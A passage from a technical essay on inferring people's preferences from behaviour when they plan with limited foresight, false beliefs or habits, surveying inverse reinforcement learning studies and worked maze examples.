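Even if all the pairs predict the same behaviour, it matters which one is right, because people also use inferred preferences to judge what would be good for someone. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car ownership in Denmark, which taxes new cars heavily. Economists inferred drivers' preferences from the cars they owned and traded under the existing taxes. They then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce pollution. If buyers thought only a year or two ahead, the same purchases would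 imply different preferences, and some of the calculated benefits might not exist.

### Assumptions that could break the tie

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" because observation alone cannot supply them.

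An observer could start by assuming something about how people plan. Assuming that people usually act in their own favour is enough to rule out the visitor who hates both prizes. The Boltzmann model assumes much more. If people make good use of limited thought, resource rationality might offer an assumption of intermediate strength. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt this would work in practice. Many biases might be efficient in the environments where people evolved, but working this out would be extremely difficult and would assume that people's goals match what evolution selected for.

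Another approach is to learn how people plan in tasks where the reward is known, then apply this to tasks where the reward is unknown. Most experiments on planning depth make the reward known by paying participants for points. Applying the results to another task requires people to plan the same way in both, which is doubtful for people new to a task. Planning depth changed with practice in four-in-a-row and with time pressure in several experiments, so a depth measured in a familiar maze could be too high for a new one.

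The observer could also ask people what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. These problems are serious for questions about how to live, but less so for asking a visitor whether they would rather have 2 or 10. An answer is still behaviour, so the observer has to assume that people usually say what they mean, but that seems easier to accept than assuming that they plan perfectly.

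Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he is ahead. Either line of reasoning leads to the same call. Clicks and eye movements can partly show how a person reached a decision, but researchers still have to interpret them.

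### Moving the far reward closer

A few modest assumptions help separate preferences from planning limits in the junction maze. Suppose the observer knows that the near reward is worth 2 and considers two values for the far one, 0 and 10. The visitor plans either over the whole maze or to a depth of 3, with β = 1 in both cases. After seeing the visitor turn left, the observer moves the far reward to within three steps of the junction, and the same visitor now turns right.

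| Candidate explanation | Left in the original maze | Right in the changed maze | Both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole maze, far reward worth 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Whole maze, far reward worth 10 | 0.00034 | 0.9997 | 0.00034 |
| Depth 3, far reward worth 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Depth 3, far reward worth 10 | 0.88 | 0.9997 | 0.88 |

After the right turn, an observer who assumes that the visitor plans over the whole maze favours the false value of 0 less strongly than before, but still by about 313 to 1. An observer who assumes a planning depth of 3 favours the true value by about 8 to 1.

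Even if the first observer can choose beta, the full-horizon model still fits the visitor's choices poorly. Without discounting, distance makes no difference in that model, so it must give a left turn the same probability in both mazes. The highest probability it can give the observed choices is ½ in each maze, or ¼ for the pair. This happens when the two rewards are equally valuable, which makes the visitor look indifferent, or when beta is 0, which makes the visitor look random. A depth-3 model with a high beta gives the pair a probability close to 1. If the visitor made the same two choices ten times, the evidence would favour the depth-3 model by about a million to 1. But someone who has never considered limited depth would not make this comparison.

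The observer does not need to be sure about the planning limit beforehand. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the planning depth is 3 and start out undecided about the far reward. After one pair of choices, the probability that the far reward is worth 10 is 46%. It rises to 88% after a second identical pair and 98% after a third.

A visitor who plans over the whole maze but discounts by 0.6 per step would make the same two choices, so the observer would need another test, such as making the far reward much larger. A planner that goes left in the first maze and right in the second, whatever the visitor wants, would also fit the choices perfectly. The calculation works because the observer has excluded such planners from the list.

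### When the visitor has the rules wrong

A false belief about the rules can lead to the same choices as a short planning depth. A visitor might plan over the whole maze but think there is a 90% chance that a door on the way to the far prize is locked. To them, the right arm is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, so they take the 2 on the left, which is a good plan given what they believe. If the prize moves close enough for them to see that the way is open, they go right, just as a depth-3 visitor would.

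Different combinations of beliefs and preferences can also lead to exactly the same choices. Someone who values the far prize at 10 and thinks the door has a 10% chance of being open assigns the right arm the same value as someone who knows the door is open and values the prize at 1. However many visits to the original maze we observed, we could not tell these two people apart unless their beliefs changed.

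*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method of reward inference based on the idea that people may act sensibly on mistaken beliefs about what their actions do. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), the method first estimates these beliefs from people's behaviour in tasks with known rewards. One test used a lunar-landing game, in which a player who underestimates the engine's power might fire it for too long and drift upwards. An observer who assumes that the player understands the physics could conclude that the player wants to stay in the air.

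False beliefs may also explain some of the apparent habit in the two-step task, where the first choice usually leads to one pair of options but occasionally to the other. A participant who wrongly believes that the usual routes sometimes swap might land on the less likely pair, win, and take this as a sign of a swap. Repeating the first choice is then good planning given that belief, but a habit learner would also repeat it. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argued for this explanation and found that more detailed instructions led people to choose mainly as planners would. Explaining the rules again may therefore be an easy way to find out whether a strange choice came from a misunderstanding.

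Sometimes the observer lacks information that the person has. For example, the visitor who turns left may know that the door on the right is locked. The unseen shocks in the economists' derivation of the Boltzmann model can represent such information.

### When the visitor is still finding out

A newcomer may also choose something to learn about it. Suppose someone will visit the junction maze ten times. They know that the right-hand prize is worth 10 to them, but the left-hand prize is unfamiliar. They think there is a 90% chance it is worth 2 to them and a 10% chance it is worth 20. On a single visit, the left arm is worth only 3.8 on average, so they should go right. Over ten visits, always going right earns 100, while trying the left prize once and then taking whichever is better earns an average of 102.8. Trying the left prize is worthwhile if they expect to make at least eight visits.

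If the prize turns out to be worth 2, this visitor turns left on the first visit and right on later ones. An observer who treats each visit as a separate choice will misread the first turn, but four right turns are enough to outweigh it. More visits correct this error but reinforce the one caused by a planning limit.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can infer from someone who is improving. The first kind of learner it considers makes mistakes, but their average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. When such a person repeatedly chooses among the same options, the observer can assume that they most want whatever they chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on this assumption loses at most 1 more in total than the learner. The observer still can't tell how much the person wants the other options. For example, someone who always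 orders the same dish may dislike the rest of the menu or like all of it equally.

The second kind of learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula and gradually forms more accurate estimates of the rewards. This person still sometimes chooses worse options, at rates that depend on their value. The observer can estimate the differences in reward by counting how often the person chooses each option, taking the logarithms of the counts and dividing the differences between them by beta. The observer's estimates improve with time, but the guarantee is weak for options that the person rarely chooses.

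Both results rely on mistakes fading away. A depth-3 visitor who never learns what lies on the right loses 8 on most visits, however often they come. They turn left 88% of the time, so with β = 1 the counting method values the left arm at log(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2 more than the right, which would mean the far prize is worth nothing. The paper leaves bounded planners to future work.

### Learning the planner from examples

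If nobody knows exactly how people plan, an algorithm could try to learn it from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this on simulated people in random 14 × 14 grids, each containing seven squares with rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly. Others looked only a short way ahead, misjudged the chance of slipping or gave too much weight to the immediate future. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise.

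The researchers modeled the planner as a neural network that takes a layout and a reward and produces moves. In one method, they trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards. For another 1,000 examples, they adjusted the rewards until the network's moves matched the person's. A second method needed no known rewards. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. To score each method, they found the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

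| Method | All simulated people | Short-sighted | Short-sighted and noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67% | 83% | 78% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 80% | 77% | 91% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Learn planner and rewards, starting from perfect planning | 86% | 83% | 92% |
| Learn planner and rewards with no starting assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |

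The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without a starting assumption, the network found pairs of planners and rewards that matched the behaviour, but the rewards were almost unrelated to what the simulated people wanted. It still predicted behaviour best, as Steinhardt and Evans warned can happen when the inferred preferences are wrong. When the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same, it correctly predicted 63% of short-sighted people's moves, compared with 56% for the version that started by assuming perfect planning.

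Learning the planner helped on average, but it helped little when the simulated people were short-sighted and acted without noise. For these people, an exact planning program even did better than the learned planners, although it wrongly modeled them as planning over the whole task. The network was also an imperfect planner. When the simulated people planned perfectly, the exact program recovered 98% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 87%.

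Short-sightedness may have harmed the inferences so little because the algorithms were given what each person would do from every square. Even a short-sighted person heads straight for the best reward from squares near it. An observer who sees only a few routes from one entrance has much less information.

Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. On Shah and colleagues' grids, this method scored close to perfect for every type of simulated person. It also worked when a simulated robot arm reached towards a goal without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards moved an object 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

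The method works better with consistent errors than with noise, provided that people with different preferences behave differently. That condition fails in the original junction maze, where a depth-3 visitor turns left equally often whether the far prize is worth 0 or 10 to them. If the training examples were split evenly between these two values, the network's best estimate would be the average, 5.

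Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method approaches the best possible estimate as the data grow. One condition is that behaviour in training and in use comes from the same source. To interpret newcomers, the network would therefore need to train on a lot of data from newcomers, and each person is new to a task only once. On the object-moving task, performance fell from 78% to 2% when Schwarzer and colleagues cut the number of training tasks from 1,280 to 80 and the number of labelled states per task from 10,000 to 100. All the behaviour came from simulations, so the method has not been tested on the mixture of errors that real people make.

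### Changing the task to see what happens

An observer who can change the maze may not need thousands of examples. The following changes would help to distinguish four visitors who all turn left on their first visit:

| Change | Doesn't want the far prize | Looks three steps ahead | Thinks the door is probably locked | Is trying out the near prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the far prize within three steps | Left | Right | Right, if they can see that the way is open | Left at first |
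| Raise the far prize from 10 to 1,000 | Left | Left | Right | Right |
| Show them that the door is open | Left | Left | Right | Left at first |
| Let them return many times | Left | Mostly left | Left, unless they discover the truth | Right, unless they prefer the near prize |

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that watching alone can be useless, even in a simpler task. A simulated user repeatedly chooses among options that each succeed with a fixed probability. The user learns from the results but may misperceive them. The observer sees only the choices and doesn't know the true probabilities.

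To a user who overlooks a quarter of all successes, two options that succeed 80% and 40% of the time seem to succeed 60% and 30% of the time. This user behaves exactly like an attentive user whose options succeed 60% and 30% of the time. Given up to 800 choices, several statistical methods could tell the two users apart no better than chance. An observer who also saw whether each choice succeeded could distinguish them. Confusing the two would do little harm here, because both prefer the same option.

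Confirmation bias is more damaging. A user with this bias tends to disregard failures of an option they already believe in, so early luck can leave them stuck with a bad option. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds. To detect this bias, Biechy and colleagues propose making the favoured option fail on purpose. An unbiased user soon abandons it, while a biased user keeps choosing it. Sixteen forced failures in a row were enough to classify about 95% of simulated users correctly, assuming the two kinds are equally common. When users were free to switch options, the test took 27 rounds, but unbiased users had only about ten forced failures on average.

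The same intervention is uninformative about the user who overlooks some successes, because that user perceives failures correctly. A change to the task is useful only if the competing explanations predict different reactions to it.

Biechy and colleagues warn that sixteen failures in a row would frustrate real users, and say that systems should never fabricate outcomes. Moving a prize or explaining a rule seems less troubling because neither requires deception, but either may still change how a person plans. A visitor who has seen the far prize up close may look for it next time, so the observer should not assume that the visitor's planning depth is the same before and after the test.

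### Errors that more demonstrations do not remove

An algorithm can infer rewards from fewer demonstrations if it chooses informative mazes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested this with 100 random mazes and a simulated expert. By choosing the maze expected to add the most information, the algorithm learned as much from 20 demonstrations as it did from 100 when it took the mazes in turn.

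It often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that none of the ordinary squares was more attractive than the others. But a person who plans only a few steps ahead might also wander at random when the goals are reachable but farther away than that. An algorithm that assumes full planning would treat this as evidence that the person doesn't care about the goals.

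The paper also considers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the objective or more random than the algorithm assumes. More demonstrations reduce the error from limited data, but the guarantee on the algorithm's performance still includes a loss proportional to the expert's own loss. If the only mistake is a wrong beta, this loss grows at most with the square of the relative error, so doubling the error can quadruple the loss.

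Even this guarantee does not cover the depth-3 visitor, because it requires a single reward, close to the true one, that explains the expert's behaviour in every maze. Under the full-horizon model, the visitor seems not to want the far prize in the original maze, but to want it very much when it is close.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), the observer instead states how much reward each demonstrator might be losing and rules out only the rewards under which they would lose more. At the junction, a left turn loses the value of the far prize minus 2, so if the observer allows for a loss of up to 8, any value up to 10 remains possible. If a second person with the same preferences, who is known to lose at most 1, turns right in the same maze, that rules out values below 1. The remaining range of 1 to 10 is wide but contains the true value. If the observer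 had allowed the first visitor a loss of only 3, the limit would have been 5, which excludes the true value, and no further demonstrations could have restored it.

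## Reward inference with the planning limit built in

An observer who doesn't know how far a person plans can treat the limit as one more thing to infer. Bayes' rule then gives a joint distribution over what the person wants and how they plan:

P(R, m | D) ∝ P(D | R, m) × P(R) × P(m)

As before, R is the reward and D is the record of behaviour, while m describes the planner, for instance its depth. Summing the probabilities over every m gives the observer's belief about R. The junction maze with two candidate depths was a small case of this calculation. Since 2015, researchers have applied the same idea to planners that give in to temptation, search in short bursts or think longer in some situations than in others.

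### A doughnut shop on the way to the café

*Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015), by Owain Evans and Noah Goodman, considers planners that ignore all rewards beyond a certain time, as the depth-3 visitor does. Their 2016 paper with Andreas Stuhlmüller, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, adds false beliefs and time inconsistency.

In the main example, a man sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where he started. A perfect planner who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the closer branch, and one who preferred the café would have kept walking, so the Boltzmann model can explain his route only as a mistake.

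Hyperbolic discounting explains his behavior better. Suppose the man values the café at 14 and a doughnut at 6, and divides each reward by one plus the number of steps to it. The closer doughnut shop is four steps away, the other is five and the café is eight. At the start, the café is worth 14/9 ≈ 1.56 to him and the closer doughnut 6/5 = 1.2, so he heads for the café. On the way, one step from the other shop, the doughnut is worth 6/2 = 3 and the café only 14/5 = 2.8, so he goes in. Someone with the same preferences who foresaw this could take a ten-step route to the café that avoids the shop. At the start, that route is worth 14/11 ≈ 1.27, still more than the closer doughnut.

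The method interprets a route by simulating planners with different rewards, beliefs and degrees of discounting, then using Bayes' rule to work out which combinations probably produced it. For example, someone who walks to a closed restaurant may have wanted to eat there and not known it was closed.

Evans and his co-authors also asked people to explain the same choices. Like the model, people often attributed them to temptation or false beliefs. This shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble those of human observers, but not that either are right about what a real diner wants.

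### Planning in short bursts

Simulating a complete plan for every possible goal takes too long except in small tasks. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, avoid this by assuming that people make only partial plans. Their simulated person explores a limited number of positions, follows the best partial route found, and plans again when that route runs out or something unexpected happens.

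The person searches with A*, a standard algorithm that explores positions in order of their estimated total number of steps, which is the steps taken so far plus a guess at the number left. The number of positions the person can explore is random and averaged 38 in the main tests. The search occasionally explores a worse position first, but with the main noise setting, a position that seems one step worse than another is about 22,000 times less likely to be explored next.

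The inference method is called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It starts with a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every observed move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. It extends a plan only when the person has reached the end of it, so it never has to solve the whole task for every goal. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, it copies them and drops those with little weight.

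Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in four tasks. A taxi had to deliver a passenger, a player had to collect one of three gems from behind locked doors, a person had to spell a word with lettered blocks, and an intruder had to carry out certain attacks on computer servers. They compared the method with two versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, both using the Boltzmann model. One version calculated values for positions chosen at random. The other concentrated on the positions the agent would go on to visit, information that would not be available in live use.

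The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first, after a quarter and then three quarters of the agent's moves.

| Task | Possible goals | Planning in bursts | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53%, 67% | 33%, 92% | 42%, 86% |
| Gems | 3 | 74%, 74% | 33%, 33% | 44%, 80% |
| Words | 5 | 78%, 91% | 42%, 56% | 73%, 96% |
| Intrusion | 20 | 65%, 87% | 5%, 5% | 94%, 100% |

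The ordinary Boltzmann version did no better than guessing in the gem and intrusion tasks, largely because its values had not settled after 250,000 updates. When it had advance knowledge, it beat the new method at the later point in every task. The new method's main advantage was therefore lower computation, although it also recognised the goal earlier in three of the four tasks. In the gem task, the new method averaged 0.86 seconds per move, compared with 154 seconds for the ordinary version. In the much smaller taxi task, the new method was slower.

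The simulated agents in this test either planned perfectly or planned in exactly the way the method assumes, which made their goals easier to infer. A small test with five real people is more informative. Each person solved 30 puzzles, and at the three-quarter point the method ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the word task. Guessing would have been right 33% and 20% of the time. The published results don't include comparable scores for the Boltzmann model, so it is unclear how much the limited planner helped.

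### Slips, bad plans and misspelled words

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two more kinds of error to this planner. The simulated person sometimes makes a move they did not intend, and sometimes pursues a slightly wrong version of their goal. For example, someone who wants to spell "pear" with blocks may build "paer" before correcting it.

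The length of a mistake helps distinguish a slip from a bad plan. If someone takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys, the step may have been a slip. If they walk all the way to the bus stop first, they probably forgot the keys when they planned the trip. If people take an unintended step 5% of the time, the probability of ten in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion, but a single bad plan could produce all ten. The Boltzmann model treats each wrong step as a separate error, so it greatly underestimates how often people make long mistakes.

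To test the model, Alanqary and colleagues had 18 people watch 16 scripted routes through the gem puzzle and judge which gem the player wanted. Each key opens only one door. In one route, the player uses a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem instead of collecting two other keys, and then gets stuck at the second door. As soon as the first door opened, observers were confident that the player wanted the red gem. The Boltzmann model instead lowered the red gem's probability, because a perfect planner would have known that the gem was now out of reach. It favoured the yellow gem, which required no keys.

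Across all the routes, the new model's judgments correlated with the observers' at 0.87. The model did slightly worse than simpler ones on routes with only slips, but much better on routes with bad plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had found a similar pattern in an earlier study with eight observers. Their method's judgments correlated with the observers' at 0.89, and the Boltzmann model's at 0.51. The researchers scripted the routes in the later study, so the player had no real preferences to recover. The results mainly support the claim that people expect others to plan imperfectly.

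Both methods also choose from a fixed list of goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) removes this restriction by having an AI model propose goals as short programs, so that a robot can learn a chore from one to three demonstrations. However, it assumes that the demonstrator plans almost perfectly apart from Boltzmann noise.

### Consistent errors without a known cause

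An observer may notice that someone keeps making the same mistake without knowing why. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, propose a model for this situation. In the usual Boltzmann model, a person makes a fresh, noisy choice at every step. In theirs, the person makes one noisy choice of a whole policy and then sticks to it:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person with a bad one will keep making the same errors.

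Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken A for four days. The usual model still predicts that they will take B on the fifth day, because its prediction doesn't depend on earlier choices.

To see how the new model learns, suppose each person takes their usual route 90% of the time and each of two other routes 5% of the time. Before watching a person, the observer thinks their usual route is B with 80% probability, A with 15% and C with 5%. The probability that the person takes A on the first day is then about 18%. If they do, the probability that they take it again on the second day is about 70%, and after four days in a row of taking A it is about 90%. If the model treated each day as independent, the probability would stay at 18%.

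Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The game has too many possible policies to list, so they trained a neural network to produce a wide variety of good ones. They then trained a second network to predict a player's next action from everything the player had done so far in the episode.

In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The new model did almost as well as a network trained to copy recorded human players, although it could learn a player's habits only from the current episode, which lasted less than three minutes. Simulated robots trained with the new model also worked better with a simulated human partner than those trained with the Boltzmann model.

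These tests assume that the players' reward is known. Laidlaw and Dragan expect that a better model of behaviour will also improve reward inference, but they leave this to future work. The junction maze suggests that the improvement might be partial. Suppose the observer assumes that a visitor always turns left or always turns right, and that the visitor chooses between these habits by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and the value of a single visit. The first left turn shifts the odds by about 2,600 to 1, as before, towards the false answer that the far reward is worth 0 rather than 10. Further left turns add nothing, since the habit already explains them. In the usual model, five left turns would shift the odds by about 10¹⁷ to 1. The new model allows for consistent errors, so the observer would not become more certain with each turn. But the first turn would still mislead them, because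 the model still assumes that people rarely make errors that lose them a lot of reward.

### Inferring how long someone thinks

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer how much computation a person does before acting. In their introductory example, a walker chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find. When the orange star is harder to find, the walker goes to the blue one, even though the best route to the orange star isn't any longer. The Boltzmann model can't explain this switch, because the values of the two options haven't changed.

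The budget b can vary from one decision to the next, so the model adds up the possibilities:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b | person) × P(a | s, R, b)

The first probability is how often the person uses each budget, and the second is the chance that someone with that budget would take action a. Learning means finding the rewards and budget probabilities that make the recorded actions most likely.

Running a separate search for every budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use algorithms that can stop at any point and give their best answer so far. A search that looks 20 steps ahead includes every shorter search, so one run gives the predictions for all 20 budgets.

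The first test of the method used mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. Simulated walkers looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and used a rough estimate of value beyond that. The method predicted 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model with fitted values of beta and 16% for a model with a fixed 20-step lookahead. Guessing at random among four directions would get 25% right, so the other two models must have been systematically wrong or poorly fitted to the data.

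The method recovered the walkers' budgets almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues also knew the true rewards, but they don't report how well the method recovered them. They suggest that errors in the inferred rewards caused all the remaining mistakes in the method's predictions. Rewards may therefore be harder to infer than budgets, even when the method's model of the planner is exactly right.

The second test used 948 games in which one person described a colour and another had to pick it out of three. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if the listener could confuse it with another purple patch. The budget here is the number of rounds of reasoning about what the other person will understand. The researchers knew which colour each speaker had been assigned, so they could check whether the models inferred the speaker's intention correctly.

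When they let the budget depend on the players' skill, the model identified the colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. The budget model did worse when the budget depended on the difficulty of the round, scoring 82.7% against the Boltzmann version's 83.5%. A model that took the words literally scored 83.3%. The inferred budgets made sense, because stronger players seemed to reason more about their listeners, but they barely helped the model identify the colour.

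The third test was chess. The budgets again made sense, rising with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. Letting them vary with the player's rating raised the share of moves predicted correctly to 44.17%. A rival model scored 43.77% by keeping the amount of search fixed and varying how much players relied on their first impression of a move. Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone wanted to win and learned the value of positions beforehand from about six million moves, so they did not infer the players' preferences in this test.

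### Several planning depths with one reward

A person's planning depth can also change from moment to moment. Kim and colleagues model this with four planners that have the same reward but different horizons. In their pedestrian game, the planners add up rewards over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps. In the highway game, they use 12, 16, 20 or 24 steps, which correspond to 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Each planner also learns an estimate of what comes after its horizon.

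The algorithm learns a separate reward for each participant by repeating two stages. First, the four planners play the game, and the algorithm adjusts the reward so that it favours the participant's moves over theirs. Then the planners train on the new reward until the next round. The reward and the planners are final after 20,000 rounds in the pedestrian game or 3,000 on the highway. The algorithm then trains a small network, called a router, directly on the participant's moves to weight each planner according to the current situation.

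Kim and colleagues tested several versions on episodes held out from training. The table shows the percentage of moves each version predicted correctly.

| Method | Pedestrian | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inference, no planning limit | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| One fixed horizon | 61.0 | 65.4 |
| Four horizons, weights fixed within an episode | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| Four horizons, weights change with the situation | 64.7 | 71.8 |
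| Copying the participant without inferring a reward | 68.9 | 79.4 |

In the pedestrian game, a single fixed horizon accounted for about six of the ten percentage points gained over standard inference. On the highway, almost half the gain came from letting the weights change with the situation. Some of this gain may have little to do with foresight, since the router can choose whichever planner behaves most like the participant.

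The network that copied participants without inferring a reward predicted best in both games. In the highway game, however, always predicting "no action" would have matched the copying network and beaten every method that inferred a reward, because participants neither steered nor changed speed in 79.4% of the test steps.

Accuracy on individual moves is therefore a poor measure for the highway game, but other measures also favour the new method. For every participant in both games, it gave their actual moves a higher probability than standard inference did. The standard model also apparently played the pedestrian game too well to imitate participants realistically. When Kim and colleagues let the fitted models play by themselves, the standard model crossed successfully 27 percentage points more often than participants did, compared with 8 points more often for the new model.

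It is less clear whether the router measures how far people look ahead. Near vehicles, it gave more weight to short horizons in the pedestrian game but to long ones on the highway. The size of the highway shift also varied between training runs, with an average correlation of only about 0.2. Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it by putting participants under time pressure. They also note that if people simply choose more randomly near vehicles, the router could wrongly infer a change in depth.

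The method takes 4.0 to 4.4 times as much processor time per training round as standard inference, and for the highway game it has 4.1 times as many adjustable parameters. Training the model of one person in the pedestrian game took up to 75 hours. Running the four planners on separate processors shortens training but does not reduce the total computation.

Using a single horizon for everyone takes less computation. Matt Barnes and colleagues (2024) used a ten-step horizon in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, the study of 110 million trips that Rawat and Rust describe. According to Kim and colleagues, it predicted routes at least as well as an infinite horizon. This doesn't show that drivers look only ten steps ahead, because after ten steps the algorithm switches to a planner that needs less computation but still finds a way to the destination. The horizon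 mainly saves computation.

### Do these methods recover preferences better?

Many of these tests measure how well a method predicts behaviour. To test whether it recovers preferences, researchers need to know what the person wanted and compare that with what the method inferred. The table groups the tests by what the researchers knew about people's preferences.

| Test | Who acted | What the researchers knew | Result for the inferred goal or reward |
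|---|---|---|---|
| Four planning tasks | Simulated agents | The goal | Better than the ordinary Boltzmann version in most tasks, but worse late on than the version with advance knowledge |
| Gem and word puzzles | 5 people | The goal | Correct 79% and 73% of the time, with no rival's score |
| Maze with five exits | Simulated walkers | The rewards and budgets | No score for the rewards |
| Colour game | Pairs of people | The intended colour | About equal to the Boltzmann version, or slightly worse |
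| Overcooked and chess | People | The objective, which the models assumed | Not tested |
| Pedestrian and highway games | 52 and 47 people | The scoring rules, but not what each person wanted | Similar to the reward from standard inference |

Only the puzzles and the colour game involved real people whose goal the researchers knew. In both, the method had to pick the goal from a short list, which is easier than working out how much more someone wants one thing than another. A guide in the junction maze would need to know that if the far reward came with a toll.

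The rewards inferred by the new and standard methods had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the pedestrian game and 0.86 in the highway game. When Kim and colleagues retrained the new method from a different starting point, its rewards correlated with those from its first run at about 0.80 in the pedestrian game and 0.87 in the highway game. Changing the model of planning therefore altered the inferred reward only slightly more than repeating the training did.

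However, both methods received some of the same information about the reward. During training, their planners lost points for collisions, and in the pedestrian game they also gained points for getting across, so their agreement about the value of avoiding cars is less impressive. Kim and colleagues do not treat either inferred reward as the true one.

Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if a model can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, it can't infer the right reward when it is unknown. This is a good reason to test a model's predictions first, but accurate predictions don't guarantee that it will infer the right reward. In Kim and colleagues' games, predictions improved while the inferred rewards stayed much the same. In the junction maze, two models could predict equally well but give completely different accounts of what the visitor wants.
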